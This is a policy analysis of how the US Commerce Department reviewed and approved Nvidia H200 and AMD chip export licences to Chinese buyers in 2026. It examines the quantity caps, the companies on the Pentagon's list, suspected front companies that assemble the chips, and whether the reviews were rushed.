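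A standard ceiling can still be sensible because it is quick to apply and limits the damage if officials misjudge a buyer. But it replaces judging the quantity case by case, and BIS has not published its reasoning for the ceiling. Many of the approvals were also below the ceiling. If Alibaba's chips came under one licence, the three largest buyers used five licences for 375,000 chips, and the other 16 licences averaged about 31,600 chips each.

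Officials may have set BYD's quantity at 4,000 chips to match what a carmaker needs. It is equally possible that the exporter asked for 4,000 and got them all. Comparing the requested and approved quantities for each application would show how often officials changed the number, and whether they ever reduced it to anything other than 75,000.

The cap on sales to China could be a much tighter limit for AMD than for Nvidia, whose H200 has been on sale for longer and in greater numbers. AMD's two licences, for sales to Tencent and ByteDance, cover 150,000 chips in total, so AMD would need to have shipped at least 300,000 MI325Xs to American customers before it could export them all. AMD began selling the chip in late 2024 and launched its successor in mid-2025, which left little time to build up American sales.

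### What kinds of buyers BIS approved

The buyers included internet companies, data-centre operators, carmakers, a games company, an investment firm and Tesla's Shanghai unit. This variety suggests that BIS had no list of favoured industries and accepted most kinds of civilian business, which is consistent with the January rule.

The approval of Tesla's unit is the easiest to defend because its parent is American and so answers to American courts and regulators. Tesla also has a clear reason to want the chips in China. Elon Musk told investors in January 2025 that China would not let Tesla send driving videos abroad for training and the United States would not let it do the training in China.

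The carmakers and the games company also have fairly specific uses for the chips, which would make misuse easier to notice. The investment firm is harder to assess, because it could use the chips to predict market prices and later switch them to something else. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI developers, grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that had bought thousands of Nvidia chips.

Data-centre operators and the large internet companies are the hardest to review, because a review would need to focus on the customers who rent their chips. Such a review could reasonably take longer than a review of Tesla.

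Some evidence suggests that the applications did not reflect these differences. The committee said that every application from Nvidia and AMD rated the risk of diversion as "low", according to Inquisitr. The exporters chose these ratings themselves and have an interest in choosing the lowest one. Officials may have reached different conclusions. But reviewers cannot use the ratings to decide which buyer to examine first if Tesla and a company that rents chips to thousands of customers have the same one.

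Press reports of "approved companies" can also mix up buyers and sellers. In May, Reuters counted about ten approved buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the online retailer JD.com. The manufacturers Lenovo and Foxconn were approved as distributors. According to Quartz, Lenovo confirmed to Reuters that it was "one of several companies approved to sell H200 in China".

A distributor and a final buyer may be approved for the same chips. If Lenovo has permission to handle 20,000 chips for a carmaker, adding Lenovo's 20,000 to the carmaker's 20,000 would count the same chips twice. Nvidia's applications also named several lesser-known companies that would assemble or install the chips. The committee suspects some of these companies of being fronts for smugglers.

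### Which buyers were on the Pentagon's list when BIS approved them

Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and BYD together received approval for 272,000 chips, about 31% of the total. All four are now on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former official and critic of the approvals, called it "astonishing" that such companies had received over 30% of the chips sent to China.

McGuire's figure is right only for approvals, and only if one uses today's list. BIS recorded the chips as "approved, not shipped", so its records don't show which companies received any. When BIS drew up its summary on 11 May, Tencent was the only one of the four companies on the list, and its 150,000 chips were 17% of the total. The other three, with 122,000 chips, were added on 8 June.

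However, officials had good reason to expect the later listings. On 13 February the Pentagon sent a new list for publication that named Alibaba, Baidu and BYD. The notice appeared briefly on the website of the Federal Register, the government's official journal, before a message replaced it saying an agency had asked to withdraw it, according to the Washington Examiner's *Government withdraws published annual list of companies with Chinese military ties* (2026). The government gave no explanation.

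Bloomberg Law's *US Briefly Names Alibaba, Baidu as Firms Aiding China's Military* (2026) noted that the notice came shortly before Trump's expected trip to China in April. The Pentagon may have withdrawn it to avoid upsetting the talks, or because it found a mistake. The first explanation seems more likely for these three companies, since the Pentagon named them all again in June.

BIS granted Nvidia's first H200 licence in February, for small quantities, so it probably approved Alibaba's 75,000 chips after the Pentagon had tried to list the company. The withdrawn notice had no legal force, but the evidence behind it presumably still existed, and Defense could have used that evidence in its recommendation on the licence. If Defense recommended approval or did not reply, the government should be able to explain why the same evidence justified listing Alibaba in June.

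Very few H200s had reached China by mid-July, so nearly all deliveries came after the June listings. BIS can revise, suspend or revoke a licence at any time, so it had a chance to reconsider the approvals for Alibaba, Baidu and BYD before many chips could have reached them. Auditors should ask whether BIS or Defense did so.

The listings themselves differ in ways that a simple count hides. The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives the Pentagon's reasons:

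| Company | Ties the Pentagon cited |
|---|---|
| Tencent | An indirect affiliation with the Chinese armed forces |
| Alibaba | Affiliations with the industry ministry and with the agency that oversees state-owned companies |
| Baidu | The same as Alibaba |
| BYD | The same as Alibaba, plus a link to a zone for companies that combine military and civilian work |

Tencent is the only one of the four companies for which the Pentagon cited a tie to the armed forces themselves. It was also the only one on the Pentagon's list by 11 May, yet it received more chips than the other three combined. If Pentagon listings had strongly influenced the review, Tencent's applications should have been the hardest to approve.

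Tencent's listing doesn't prove that the approval was wrong. The notice does not describe Tencent's affiliation or give any evidence for it, and an indirect affiliation could be anything from a joint research project to a shared investor. Tencent has said that it is neither a military company nor a military supplier. Officials may have known about the listing, examined the tie and found it too slight to make Tencent a military end user.

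### Approvals after 11 May

BIS's summary was six months old when the committee published it, and officials seem to have kept approving sales in the meantime. The total of 879,868 chips therefore covers only the first five months of the policy and had probably risen by November.

In July, Reuters identified three more approved companies, based on documents and two sources. ZTE Kangxun Telecom, a unit of the telecoms equipment maker ZTE, and Maginfra, a server maker, could buy H200s. A subsidiary of the cloud company Kingsoft could use AMD chips. Reuters described them as among the latest to receive approval but did not date the licences, so some may be in the May summary. J News Network reported that Maginfra's name, for example, appears on several of the Nvidia applications in the released records. The Reuters story, carried by The Standard as *ZTE among Chinese firms licensed to purchase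 Nvidias H200 chips documents show*, noted that earlier reports had mostly named large internet groups and electronics distributors. *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) also described a widening group of buyers.

ZTE is a striking choice because of its history with BIS. In April 2018, BIS barred ZTE and ZTE Kangxun, the same subsidiary, from receiving American exports after finding that they had made false statements about disciplining employees involved in illegal sales to Iran and North Korea. BIS lifted the ban three months later, after ZTE agreed to pay a $1 billion penalty and accept outside monitoring of its compliance.

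BIS had a strong reason to check ZTE's application independently, because H200 licences depend heavily on what buyers say about themselves and their customers, and BIS had already caught ZTE making false statements. However, a company can reform in eight years, and the monitoring may have given American officials an unusually good view of ZTE's business.

The later approvals are also the best test of how much the Pentagon's list matters. BIS can say that Alibaba, Baidu and BYD were not yet on the list when it approved sales before 8 June, but not when it granted them any licence afterwards. A complete record would need to include those licences, any change to the 75,000 limit, and Defense's recommendation on each application.

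## Checking the companies that assemble and install the chips

A company that buys H200s usually can't use them as delivered. Nvidia commonly supplies the chips on baseboards that hold eight each, and a server maker adds ordinary processors, memory, networking, power supplies and cooling. Other firms may install the finished servers and run the data centre. An approval for 75,000 chips therefore means about 9,375 baseboards, which may pass through several little-known companies before the buyer can use them.

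BIS has to judge the companies that assemble and install the chips as well as the buyer. In September and November 2026, New York Times reporters visited the registered addresses of two companies that BIS had approved, Maginfra and New Matrix, and found offices that looked empty.

### Why a licence names more than the buyer

BIS's regulations distinguish the purchaser from the intermediate consignee (an agent who helps deliver the goods), the ultimate consignee (the main recipient abroad) and the end user. One company can fill several of these roles. Officials can use the names to check each party against their restricted lists and, if chips disappear, to find out who last had them.

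Each type of intermediary could breach a licence in a different way. An assembler handles loose boards, which are small and valuable, and could report some as faulty and sell them. An installer could put servers in a building the licence doesn't mention. A data-centre operator could leave every server in place and rent the computing power to someone the licence excludes. Inspectors who counted chips at the buyer's site might notice the missing boards and servers, but they would not detect the rented computing power.

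Even a small diversion would matter. If an assembler diverted 2% of 75,000 H200s, that would be 1,500 chips, or about 24 million TPP. BIS now requires a licence for a data centre to rent half that much computing power to Chinese companies.

The Wire China's *Chasing the Chip Smugglers* (2026) describes a smuggling ring that the Justice Department exposed on 8 December 2025, the day President Trump announced the H200 policy. One member, Hsu, placed a $55.6 million order with Lenovo for 300 baseboards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, falsely claiming that the end user was an AI company in Thailand. BIS agents detained the chips in Atlanta when he tried to export them in February 2025, and he then turned to a network of Chinese-run warehouses around New York, according to The Wire China. Although Lenovo is a large and experienced company, it relied on its customer's word about where the chips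 were going.

Installers matter for a similar reason. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that two Chinese firms had installed Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, in a story Free Malaysia Today carried as *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026). The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte said a Blackwell rack found in Shanghai was a licensed sample it had shipped to Malaysia in late 2025, according to Voltgrid News' *Gigabyte Calls Shanghai GB300 NVL72 Rack a Licensed 2025 Malaysia Sample* (2026). Nobody has confirmed how the rack got to China.

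The January 2026 rule bars listed parties from any role in a sale, but most of its questions concern the buyer and the buyer's customers. A buyer could screen its customers well and still receive its servers from an assembler that nobody had examined.

### Ownership records

The easiest check is to look the company up in China's national enterprise registry, which is public and normally shows a company's founding date, registered address, legal representative and shareholders. A reviewer can then search for other companies connected to the same people.

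English names have no legal standing in the registry, so the application needs to give the company's Chinese name or 18-digit registration code. A search for "New Matrix" alone could easily return the wrong company or none. The Taiwanese news story *美准中企經手輝達晶片 紐時揭兩公司辦公室空蕩、背景關係可疑* (三立新聞網) gives New Matrix's Chinese name as 新矩陣 and what appears to be Maginfra's as 至索.

The registry doesn't show whether a shareholder is holding a stake for somebody else. Since 2023 China has also made some commercial databases of company records harder to use from abroad. In March of that year, police raided the Beijing office of the Mintz Group, an American due-diligence firm, and detained five of its staff, so private investigators have good reason to be cautious about looking into politically sensitive companies. American officials can add intelligence that exporters don't have, provided it reaches the people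 reviewing the application.

### Site visits and their limits in China

A pre-licence check can establish that a company exists, does the work it describes and plausibly needs the goods. After delivery, officials can carry out a post-shipment verification to see whether the goods are where they should be. They would normally compare serial numbers with shipping records and ask to see the equipment running.

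Visiting an assembler is much more useful before approval than after it has shipped the servers. After shipment, an inspector would find only paperwork at the factory and would have to follow the serial numbers to the buyer's data centre. An inspector there could confirm that the chips were present that day, but not who used them or where they went the next week.

People familiar with the approvals told the Times that about two dozen Chinese firms have permission to buy or handle H200s. BIS completed only 54 pre-licence checks worldwide in fiscal year 2025, so visiting each of these firms once would require nearly half a normal year's total. That would add a lot to BIS's workload, but the effort would be small compared with the value of the chips.

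BIS also can't inspect Chinese companies whenever it likes. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, American officials arrange end-use visits through China's Ministry of Commerce, whose staff may accompany them. The company therefore knows about the visit in advance, and the ministry can delay it. The ministry delayed visits for long periods before 2022, so BIS couldn't confirm that many Chinese recipients were genuine.

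In October 2022 BIS adopted a policy to pressure governments that block its checks. If a government prevents a check for 60 days, BIS can start adding the company to its Unverified List, which makes exports to the company harder. After another 60 days without a check, BIS can start adding the company to the Entity List. China became more cooperative, and over the following year BIS removed dozens of Chinese companies from the Unverified List after completing checks on them.

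The threat works best against an established manufacturer that needs American goods for years. It would matter far less to the owners of a shell company, who could abandon it and register another. A reviewer's stronger option is to refuse the licence or ask the exporter to use a different assembler until officials can visit this one. The reviewer could also ask for a lease, electricity bills and a live video tour of the production line. A determined fraudster could fake some of these, but it would be hard to make an empty office look like a server factory.

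### New Matrix

BIS approved New Matrix in early 2026 to build H200s into AI servers. Its reported role was assembly, though some coverage, including Tom's Hardware's *Two Chinese companies cleared to buy banned Nvidia AI chips*, describes it as a buyer. Press accounts give no figure for how many chips it could handle.

Times reporters went to New Matrix's registered address, in a recently built industrial park on the north-western edge of Beijing. They found a bare grey shell with wires hanging in place of lights, according to Swanson, Huang and Bradsher (2026), in *ABD, Nvidia çipleri için onay verdi*, a Turkish edition of their article. The building's directory did not list the company, and the park's management office had no record of it. Its website had no information about employees, vacancies or company history, according to AiSeek's *US approves New Matrix for H200 chips* (2026).

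The company was 17 months old when the article came out on 7 November, so it was founded in about June 2025, six months before Trump announced the H200 sales.

New Matrix's ownership is more troubling than its office. Times of AI's *NYT* (2026), a summary of the investigation, reported that Chinese corporate filings link two of the company's main owners to businesses associated with the private equity firm Wise Road and its founder, Li Bin. BIS put Wise Road on the Entity List in December 2024 for helping China try to acquire foreign semiconductor companies. Wise Road's best-known attempt, a $1.4 billion bid for the chipmaker Magnachip, collapsed in 2021 over American security objections.

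Two analysts told the Times that, based on the records, they think New Matrix may be a front for firms associated with Wise Road. The reporting does not show that Wise Road owns or controls New Matrix, and people who invest together in one company may have no connection in another. BIS's suspended rule on companies at least half-owned by listed parties would probably not have caught the connection, because it counts only shares held by listed parties and the reported link is through individuals.

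There could be an innocent explanation for the office too. Chinese companies often register at one address and work at another, sometimes because a local government offers tax breaks. New Matrix may also have delayed fitting out the building because so few H200s were reaching China. But a company that builds thousands of servers needs a factory, testing equipment and a lot of electricity. It should give the location of that factory in its licence application, and BIS should be able to say whether anyone checked the site.

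A BIS spokesman told the Times that the office carefully reviews every application for national security risks. He added that it imposed $324 million in penalties for export violations in 2025 and had hired more than 90 enforcement officers in 2026. Those figures concern enforcement after a violation and don't explain how New Matrix passed its review. John Rizzo, a spokesman for Nvidia, replied that China's armed forces would be foolish to rely on American technology, and that Beijing tightly restricts H200 imports. His reply doesn't establish who owns New Matrix, though he may be right about the military's preferences.

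New Matrix did not respond. *爭議＋1！紐時查訪組裝輝達H200中企美國廠發現竟是「空殼」* (彭, 2026) reports that prosecutors have charged nobody and that there is no public evidence that chips licensed for New Matrix reached a forbidden user. The case is therefore much better evidence of weak vetting than of smuggling. Liza Tobin, a former China director at the National Security Council, told the New York Times that she had "a ton of concerns" about the diligence of both Commerce and Nvidia.

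### Maginfra and Aivres

The Times had reported on Maginfra in September. Its registered office also appeared to be unused, and analysts think the company may be an offshoot of Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. The United States put Inspur's parent group on the Entity List in March 2023. Maginfra, like New Matrix, had reportedly not answered requests for comment.

If the analysts are right, Maginfra would let Inspur, a listed server maker, keep working with Nvidia's chips under another name. Access to Inspur's factories and engineers would also explain how such a young company could plausibly build servers. As with New Matrix, though, the link is an inference, and BIS may have had information that contradicted it.

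When the House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing data on 19 November, it wrote that Nvidia had asked to depend on "possible chip-smuggling fronts" to supply Chinese customers. The announcement did not name them, but Maginfra appears on several of the applications. The committee said only that the smuggling was "possible", and being named in an application is not evidence that an assembler has smuggled anything.

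Aivres has an office, a long history and billions of dollars in sales, so the concern is different. The California company changed its name from Inspur after the March 2023 listing and still has Nvidia's highest partner status for computing, according to 羅 (2026), in *美媒揭輝達中資夥伴 晶片流向東南亞*, a Taiwanese account of a CBS News investigation. Aivres itself is not on the Entity List, and it did not respond to requests for comment.

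According to a Times analysis cited by CBS, Aivres exported at least $5.6 billion of advanced technology to Southeast Asia between April 2024 and February 2026. About $3 billion of this was computers containing Blackwell chips. The computers went to Aolani and Megaspeed, which both provided cloud services to Alibaba and ByteDance. The House committee is investigating Megaspeed.

These exports may well have been legal. A sale from Nvidia to Aivres inside the United States is not an export, and until November 2026 a foreign data centre could generally rent computing power to Chinese customers without a licence. But the case shows that a name search can miss a company's Chinese ownership. A reviewer who searched the Entity List for "Aivres" would find nothing, even though its Chinese parent, Inspur, is on it.

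Reviewers also should not assume that Nvidia has vetted its partners. RiCloud AI, another Californian company with a Chinese parent, became a partner ten weeks after it was founded, and Nvidia did not tell CBS what background checks it had done. The US government has not accused RiCloud of wrongdoing. Free Malaysia Today reported that Megaspeed received Nvidia's approval within four days of being created.

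### Warning signs before approval

Most of the signs in these cases existed before BIS made its decisions, and a reviewer could have found several of them without classified information.

| Warning sign | Example | Would public records have shown it in time? |
|---|---|---|
| The company is very new | New Matrix | Yes. The registry gives the founding date. |
| Its owners also appear in companies tied to a listed party | New Matrix and Wise Road | Probably. Wise Road was already listed, though New Matrix's owners could have changed after approval. |
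| It may be an offshoot of a listed manufacturer | Maginfra and Inspur | Uncertain. Analysts inferred the link, and the evidence may have emerged later. |
| It changed its name after its parent was listed | Aivres | Yes. California keeps public records of company names. |
| Its owners have ties to military suppliers | Zhejiang Yindun Cloud Technology and Shanghai Jiatang, two other approved firms | Probably, if the ties appear in shareholder records. |
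| Its registered office is empty | New Matrix and Maginfra | Not reliably. Someone would need to visit or telephone the building's managers. |
| It has no visible staff or past work | New Matrix | Partly. Anyone could read its website, but its first annual report was not due until 30 June 2026. |

Chinese regulators publish a list of companies they can't reach at their registered addresses. The list is worth checking, but a company might be absent from its office for a long time before an official notices.

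Other Chinese records can help trace chips after delivery. Bloomberg used government filings to link a Shanghai AI firm to Dell servers that Nvidia's Singapore partner Aperia had bought, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese Filings Link Nvidia Partner’s Dell Servers to Shanghai AI Firm* (2026). The servers were already in China by then.

None of these signs justifies refusal on its own. Plenty of honest companies are new, and plenty of Chinese technology investors have held shares alongside somebody on an American list. The signs are much stronger in combination. As an illustration, suppose that 5% of proposed assemblers are fronts, and that 80% of fronts but only 10% of genuine companies are under two years old. A young company then has about a 30% chance of being a front:

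(0.05 × 0.8) ÷ (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 0.30

Now suppose that half of young front companies, but only 2% of young genuine ones, have owners with ties to a listed firm. The chance that a young company with such owners is a front rises to about 91%. These percentages are invented, and real reviewers would not know the true ones. But the calculation shows why an official who dismissed each of New Matrix's problems separately could miss how worrying they were together.

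Checking ownership would not have delayed the licences much. If an analyst spent two days on each of the two dozen approved firms, the checks would take 48 working days, and several analysts could divide the work. Visits would take longer because they involve the Chinese ministry, so it would make sense to reserve them for companies with more than one warning sign.

BIS could also ask Nvidia to use a better-known assembler. This would be a small burden on honest buyers, since companies such as Lenovo and Foxconn already build AI servers on a large scale and have approval to distribute H200s. But it would shift business to a few big firms and hurt genuine newcomers. It also wouldn't remove the risk that Hsu exploited, because even a reputable server maker can be wrong about where its customer will send the chips.

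## How quickly the licences were granted and whether review was rushed

BIS approved one application for H200-class chips within 25 days. The earliest application probably took at least seven weeks and may have taken five months. These figures are only limits on how long each review could have lasted, because BIS's summary of 11 May 2026 gives the dates of the applications but not of the decisions. The summary also doesn't cover the later months in which Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who runs BIS, allegedly pressed his staff to hurry.

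### The allegations about Kessler

Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressured staff "in recent months" to approve H200 sales faster, according to its article *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, published on 19 November 2026. Two of them also said that he had sometimes told staff to approve sales over other departments' objections, as Stanciuc relayed.

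The second claim is more serious and has less support. Any agency head may tell staff to work faster, but overriding an objection is lawful only if the Operating Committee's chair makes the decision and the objecting department can appeal. It isn't clear whether Kessler's orders bypassed those steps.

All the sources are anonymous, and The Next Web, which published Stanciuc's article, had not verified their account. Stanciuc quotes no reply from Kessler or the Commerce Department. In its earlier public defences of its licensing, Commerce did not address whether Kessler overrode other departments.

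Stanciuc's account does not identify the departments that objected, the buyers they objected to or, most importantly, their reasons. If Defense argued that H200s would help the Chinese armed forces no matter who bought them, President Trump had already rejected that argument when he allowed the sales, and Kessler could reasonably tell staff not to reopen it with every application. But if Defense objected that a particular buyer rented servers to a naval laboratory, Trump's decision would not have settled that objection.

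Officials had debated AI chip exports in general before Trump decided on the H200, but neither the debate nor his reasoning required a study of individual buyers. A person familiar with the deliberations, cited in Bloomberg Government's *Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains* (2025), said officials had considered the views of national security hawks and options ranging from no AI chip exports to unlimited ones. Trump concluded that the H200 carried a lower security risk because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance.

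A November article placed the alleged pressure in "recent months", which probably means the summer and autumn, after BIS had drawn up its summary. The released data therefore omit the licences most likely to show the effects of the pressure. Finding nothing wrong with the 21 approvals in the summary would not be enough to clear Kessler.

### Nvidia's influence on the decision and the terms

Nvidia had unusual access to the people who set the policy. Jensen Huang met Trump at the White House on 3 December 2025, five days before the President announced the sales, and an exporter filed the first of the approved applications the day after the announcement. Huang, whom Nvidia's board has since reinstated as chief executive, told two House committees a year later that Trump had negotiated the deal personally. *Trump initially demanded 50% of Nvidia's China chip sales, CEO says* (Cameron, 2026)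 reports that Trump first asked for half of the proceeds, Huang offered 15%, and they settled on 25%.

Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, testified under oath the next day. *What Nvidia's Top Lawyer Told Congress About China Chip Sales* (Evans, 2026), a newsletter summary of the transcript, reported that a senior Commerce official had asked Teter to help work out the terms on which Chinese companies could buy the chips. Kessler wanted one set of terms for all the licences. Teter sent a draft to prospective buyers, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and put their edits into a proposal for the government. He then joined a call with several US agencies to discuss which conditions the buyers would accept.

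The chairmen of the two committees treated this as a reason for further investigation. They criticised Nvidia for helping companies such as Alibaba negotiate the security conditions (House Select Committee on the CCP, *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of NVIDIA General Counsel*, 2026). Their criticism has some force, since a buyer with something to hide would ask for changes that made it harder to catch.

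However, an exporter can hardly avoid consulting its customers. If a licence requires a Chinese cloud company to disclose its users and the company refuses, the exporter can't make the sale and the condition protects nobody. Teter also discussed the buyers' position openly with the agencies. That would be a proper negotiation if the agencies knew which changes the buyers had requested and could reject them.

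Nvidia reportedly wanted some of the customer checks to cover only purchases worth at least $1 billion, which could have weakened the review considerably. When Representative Ro Khanna asked about this, Teter did not remember the final threshold, but said that cloud companies might refuse the terms if they had to check smaller users in more detail.

The effect of such a threshold would depend on what it applied to. If it applied to chip orders, at $25,000 a chip it would exempt any order below 40,000 H200s, which is close to the average size of the 21 approvals. If it applied to what a cloud company's customers spent on computing, it would exempt almost all of those customers. An auditor should ask for the final wording and the reasons BIS gave for it.

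Standard terms can speed up licensing without rushing the review. If the departments agree on the conditions once, they don't need to negotiate them again for each buyer and can spend the time checking who the buyer is. But the same terms may not suit both Tesla's Shanghai unit and a company that rents chips to thousands of customers, so officials would still have to decide when a buyer needs stricter ones.

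Nvidia was also free to ask for faster review and to remind officials that the President had approved the policy. Such a request would be a problem only if officials acted on it instead of checking the buyer. Teter testified that he had spoken with Trump only once as general counsel. Gooding's *Trump Named 8 Times in Nvidia Testimony* reported that the President's name came up repeatedly in the interview, but it mainly highlighted the government's share of the revenue and the scandal over Huang's alleged affair with a Chinese businesswoman, not the pace of licensing.

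### How long the reviews could have taken

BIS had approved all 21 applications by 11 May, so each review lasted at most from the date of application until then, and may have been much shorter. For example, BIS might have approved an application made on 16 March on 1 April, after 16 days, or on 11 May, after 56 days.

The date of Nvidia's first H200 licence also sets a minimum review time for its early applications. The government granted that licence in February 2026, so BIS can't have approved any of Nvidia's H200 applications before 1 February.

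| Date of application | Shortest possible review | Longest possible review |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 (the earliest) | 54 days, if it was Nvidia's | 153 days |
| 16 March 2026 | No useful limit | 56 days |
| 16 April 2026 | No useful limit | 25 days |

Exporters filed 13 of the 21 applications before BIS published the January rule. Each of those reviews could have lasted at least 117 days, enough for the full 90-day procedure with every appeal. Most of the approvals could therefore have followed either a slow, thorough review or a quick one after nobody had looked at the file for weeks.

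The 56-day limit for the March applications is more informative. In that time, BIS could use its full nine days of screening, give the other departments their full 30 days, and still have 17 left. A dispute could also fit if officials saved just two days, because the period for appealing the chair's decision would end on day 58 if every step took the maximum time. An appeal to the higher committees would have been much harder to fit in.

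The April application is the most revealing because it took only 25 days, and each department has 30 days to reply. BIS may treat a department's silence as no objection only after those 30 days are over. If BIS followed the rules, Defense, State and Energy must each have either replied or told BIS beforehand that they did not need to see this type of application. An auditor could quickly check whether they did.

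The review of even a disputed application can lawfully finish in 25 days. BIS could refer the application on day 2, receive the recommendations by day 12 and have the chair's decision on day 17. If nobody appealed by day 22, BIS could issue the licence. That schedule is tight, and it would be surprising if three departments met it for a buyer they had never examined.

Reviewers may have already examined this buyer. If BIS had returned an earlier application for the same buyer, or had approved the buyer for a different order, they could reuse most of their work. Officials spent at most 25 days on this filing, but they may have studied the company for longer. The official count could be shorter than 25 days, because it starts only when BIS registers the application.

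### Why the latest approvals look fast

The March and April cases do not show that BIS was speeding up. The list of approvals was drawn up on 11 May, so it can include an April application only if BIS approved it quickly. It leaves out slower applications from the same week, which were still pending.

Suppose exporters filed ten applications on 16 April, and BIS approved one after 15 days, one after 30, and so on up to 150. The average review would take 82.5 days. But only the first of the ten would be on the list by 11 May, and someone who saw only that approval would think BIS needed about two weeks.

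Trump announced the policy on 8 December, so no approval under it could have taken longer than 154 days by the date of the summary. The H200 approvals would therefore look faster than the 210-day median that CSIS found among exporters with a main market in China, however slowly BIS worked.

To measure the speed properly, an analyst would need the filing date and any decision date for every application, including those refused, returned or still pending. The analyst could then calculate the share that BIS had decided within 30, 60 and 90 days, counting each pending application as undecided for as long as it had been waiting.

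### Comparison with other licences

BIS took an average of 62 days across all applications in 2025. The March approvals took less time than that, and the April one took at most 40% as long. If the 9 December application was Nvidia's, it took between 54 and 153 days and was probably slower than average.

The average covers every kind of export, so it is a poor guide to how long these reviews should have taken. One would expect a review of tens of thousands of powerful chips for a Chinese cloud company to take longer than a review of a machine part for a factory in Germany. Approving the chips in 25 days therefore needs an explanation, even though that would be an unremarkable time for the machine part.

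BIS's average for China alone would be a better comparison, but it would still mix applications reviewed under different standards. Under a presumption of denial, refusals may be quick and approvals slow. The fairest comparison would be with other large computing exports that BIS reviewed case by case and approved.

An H200 application might also move faster than the rest because BIS gave it priority. BIS processed about 30,500 applications in 2025, and 21 approvals are less than 0.1% of that number, so BIS could move them to the front of the queue with little effect on overall processing. That would be unfair to exporters who had waited longer, but reviewers could still do the work properly, since nobody may be reading the file for most of a long wait.

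### The complaint that licensing was too slow

Exporters complained that BIS had almost stopped working before anyone accused it of rushing. Reuters reported in August 2025 that thousands of applications were stalled because of turmoil at the bureau, and that one official called the backlog the longest in more than 30 years. Reuters put the average review time in fiscal year 2023 at 38 days. The 62-day average for 2025 was about 63% longer, if the two averages were measured the same way.

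Kessler, the head of BIS, allegedly pressed staff over applications for one product. A backlog would be a good reason to press them to clear old applications of every kind, but in July 2026 the Senate Banking Committee was still citing reports of indefinite delays to routine ones. BIS may have reviewed sensitive exports too quickly while taking too long over harmless ones.

The H200 applications were also delayed. In early February 2026 the Financial Times reported that a national security review was holding up sales nearly two months after Trump had announced them. The newspaper said Commerce had finished its analysis, but the State Department wanted tougher restrictions to make it harder for China to use the chips against American interests.

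The delay is some of the best evidence that the interagency review worked, at least at first. The State Department, rather than Commerce, held up the licences over its view of the risks, long enough for the press to notice. Nvidia received its first licence later that month, for small quantities. The departments may have agreed on tougher terms, or State may have given way. Comparing the conditions State proposed with those in the licence would show which happened.

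The delay does not show that officials were checking buyers, however. Officials can argue for weeks about what every licence should say without investigating any company. BIS approved New Matrix, the assembler with the empty office, in early 2026, around the time the newspaper described the review as stalled. If BIS examined that company badly, it did so while critics were complaining about slowness, and months before Kessler allegedly pressed for speed.

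### Reasons to hurry and reasons to take longer

Buyers and sellers need to know whether a sale will happen. A buyer has to arrange buildings and electricity months before its servers arrive, and may order from Huawei instead if the US licence takes too long. The H200 is already two generations behind Nvidia's newest product, so its value falls with every month of delay. If the United States has decided to allow sales of the chip, it gains little by approving harmless buyers after they have lost interest.

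Trump's decision also entitled BIS to treat the basic policy as settled. Officials who disagreed with it could say so, but they should not have tried to block it by repeatedly raising questions about individual buyers. An under secretary who saw this happening would have a duty to stop it.

Trump's decision left open which customers could buy the chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) described his announcement as allowing shipments to "approved customers". The rule required "BIS and reviewing agencies" to decide whom to approve, using the records and information in each application (Federal Register, 2026).

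That task was harder than usual in the first months. The nine certifications were new, and reviewers had no precedents for deciding questions such as whether a cloud company screened its customers well enough. About two dozen Chinese firms, some of them little known, were going to buy or handle the chips. Reviewers should get faster as they settle such questions, which is another innocent explanation for a quick approval in April.

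BIS was also short of staff. Legis1, a site that covers Congress, reported that Kessler described his enforcement unit as overburdened at a hearing on 14 July, where he defended a request for a $215 million budget increase. That unit checks foreign companies, so a shortage there limits how much licensing officers can verify. Pressing BIS to decide faster without giving it more staff is likely to mean fewer checks.

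The direct cost of taking longer is small compared with the size of the sales. Suppose Nvidia has 75,000 finished H200s in stock, worth $25,000 each, and pays 8% a year to finance them. An extra 30 days of review would cost:

75,000 × $25,000 × 0.08 × 30 ÷ 365 = about $12.3 million

That is less than 0.7% of the order's value. The main risk for Nvidia is that the customer goes elsewhere or Beijing changes its policy in the meantime. That risk might justify a quick decision for an ordinary buyer, but it is a weak reason to skip a month of inquiry into a company with obvious warning signs, because thousands of chips might be impossible to recover after a bad approval.

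Granting the licences quickly in the spring achieved little. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports Kessler's July testimony that only a "very small quantity" of the chips had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Officials could not have foreseen how slow deliveries would be, but once they knew, they had no commercial reason to leave doubts about a buyer unresolved.

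### Signs of a defective review

Speed alone is weak evidence of a bad review. Reviewing an application from a known buyer with a simple use for the chips might take only a few days, and an application that waits for months can still be approved without anyone reading it. Five defects would be stronger evidence, and an auditor could test for each by comparing two sets of records.

| Defect | Records to compare |
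|---|---|
| Missing recommendations | The date of each referral, and the date of each department's reply |
| Unrecorded objections | Officials' emails and meeting notes, and the formal recommendations |
| Skipped escalation | The chair's decision and the appeal deadline, and the date of the licence |
| Dropped conditions | The conditions that departments proposed, and those in the licence |
| Vetting left undone | The facts that the exporter certified, and what officials did to check them |

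The public evidence on whether recommendations were missing is thin and mixed. If BIS followed the rules, it must have had early replies or delegations from all three departments on the April application, and replies that early would be unusual for a large and sensitive sale. But two of The Information's sources said other departments objected to some sales, and if they did, BIS had at least consulted them about those sales.

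An auditor could test for unrecorded objections by comparing the same two sources' account with the records in the licensing system. If the sources are right, the system should contain matching recommendations to deny. If it contains only approvals and "no objection" entries, either the sources were wrong or officials objected in conversation and kept their objections out of the file. Interviews with the reviewers at Defense, State and Energy would probably show which.

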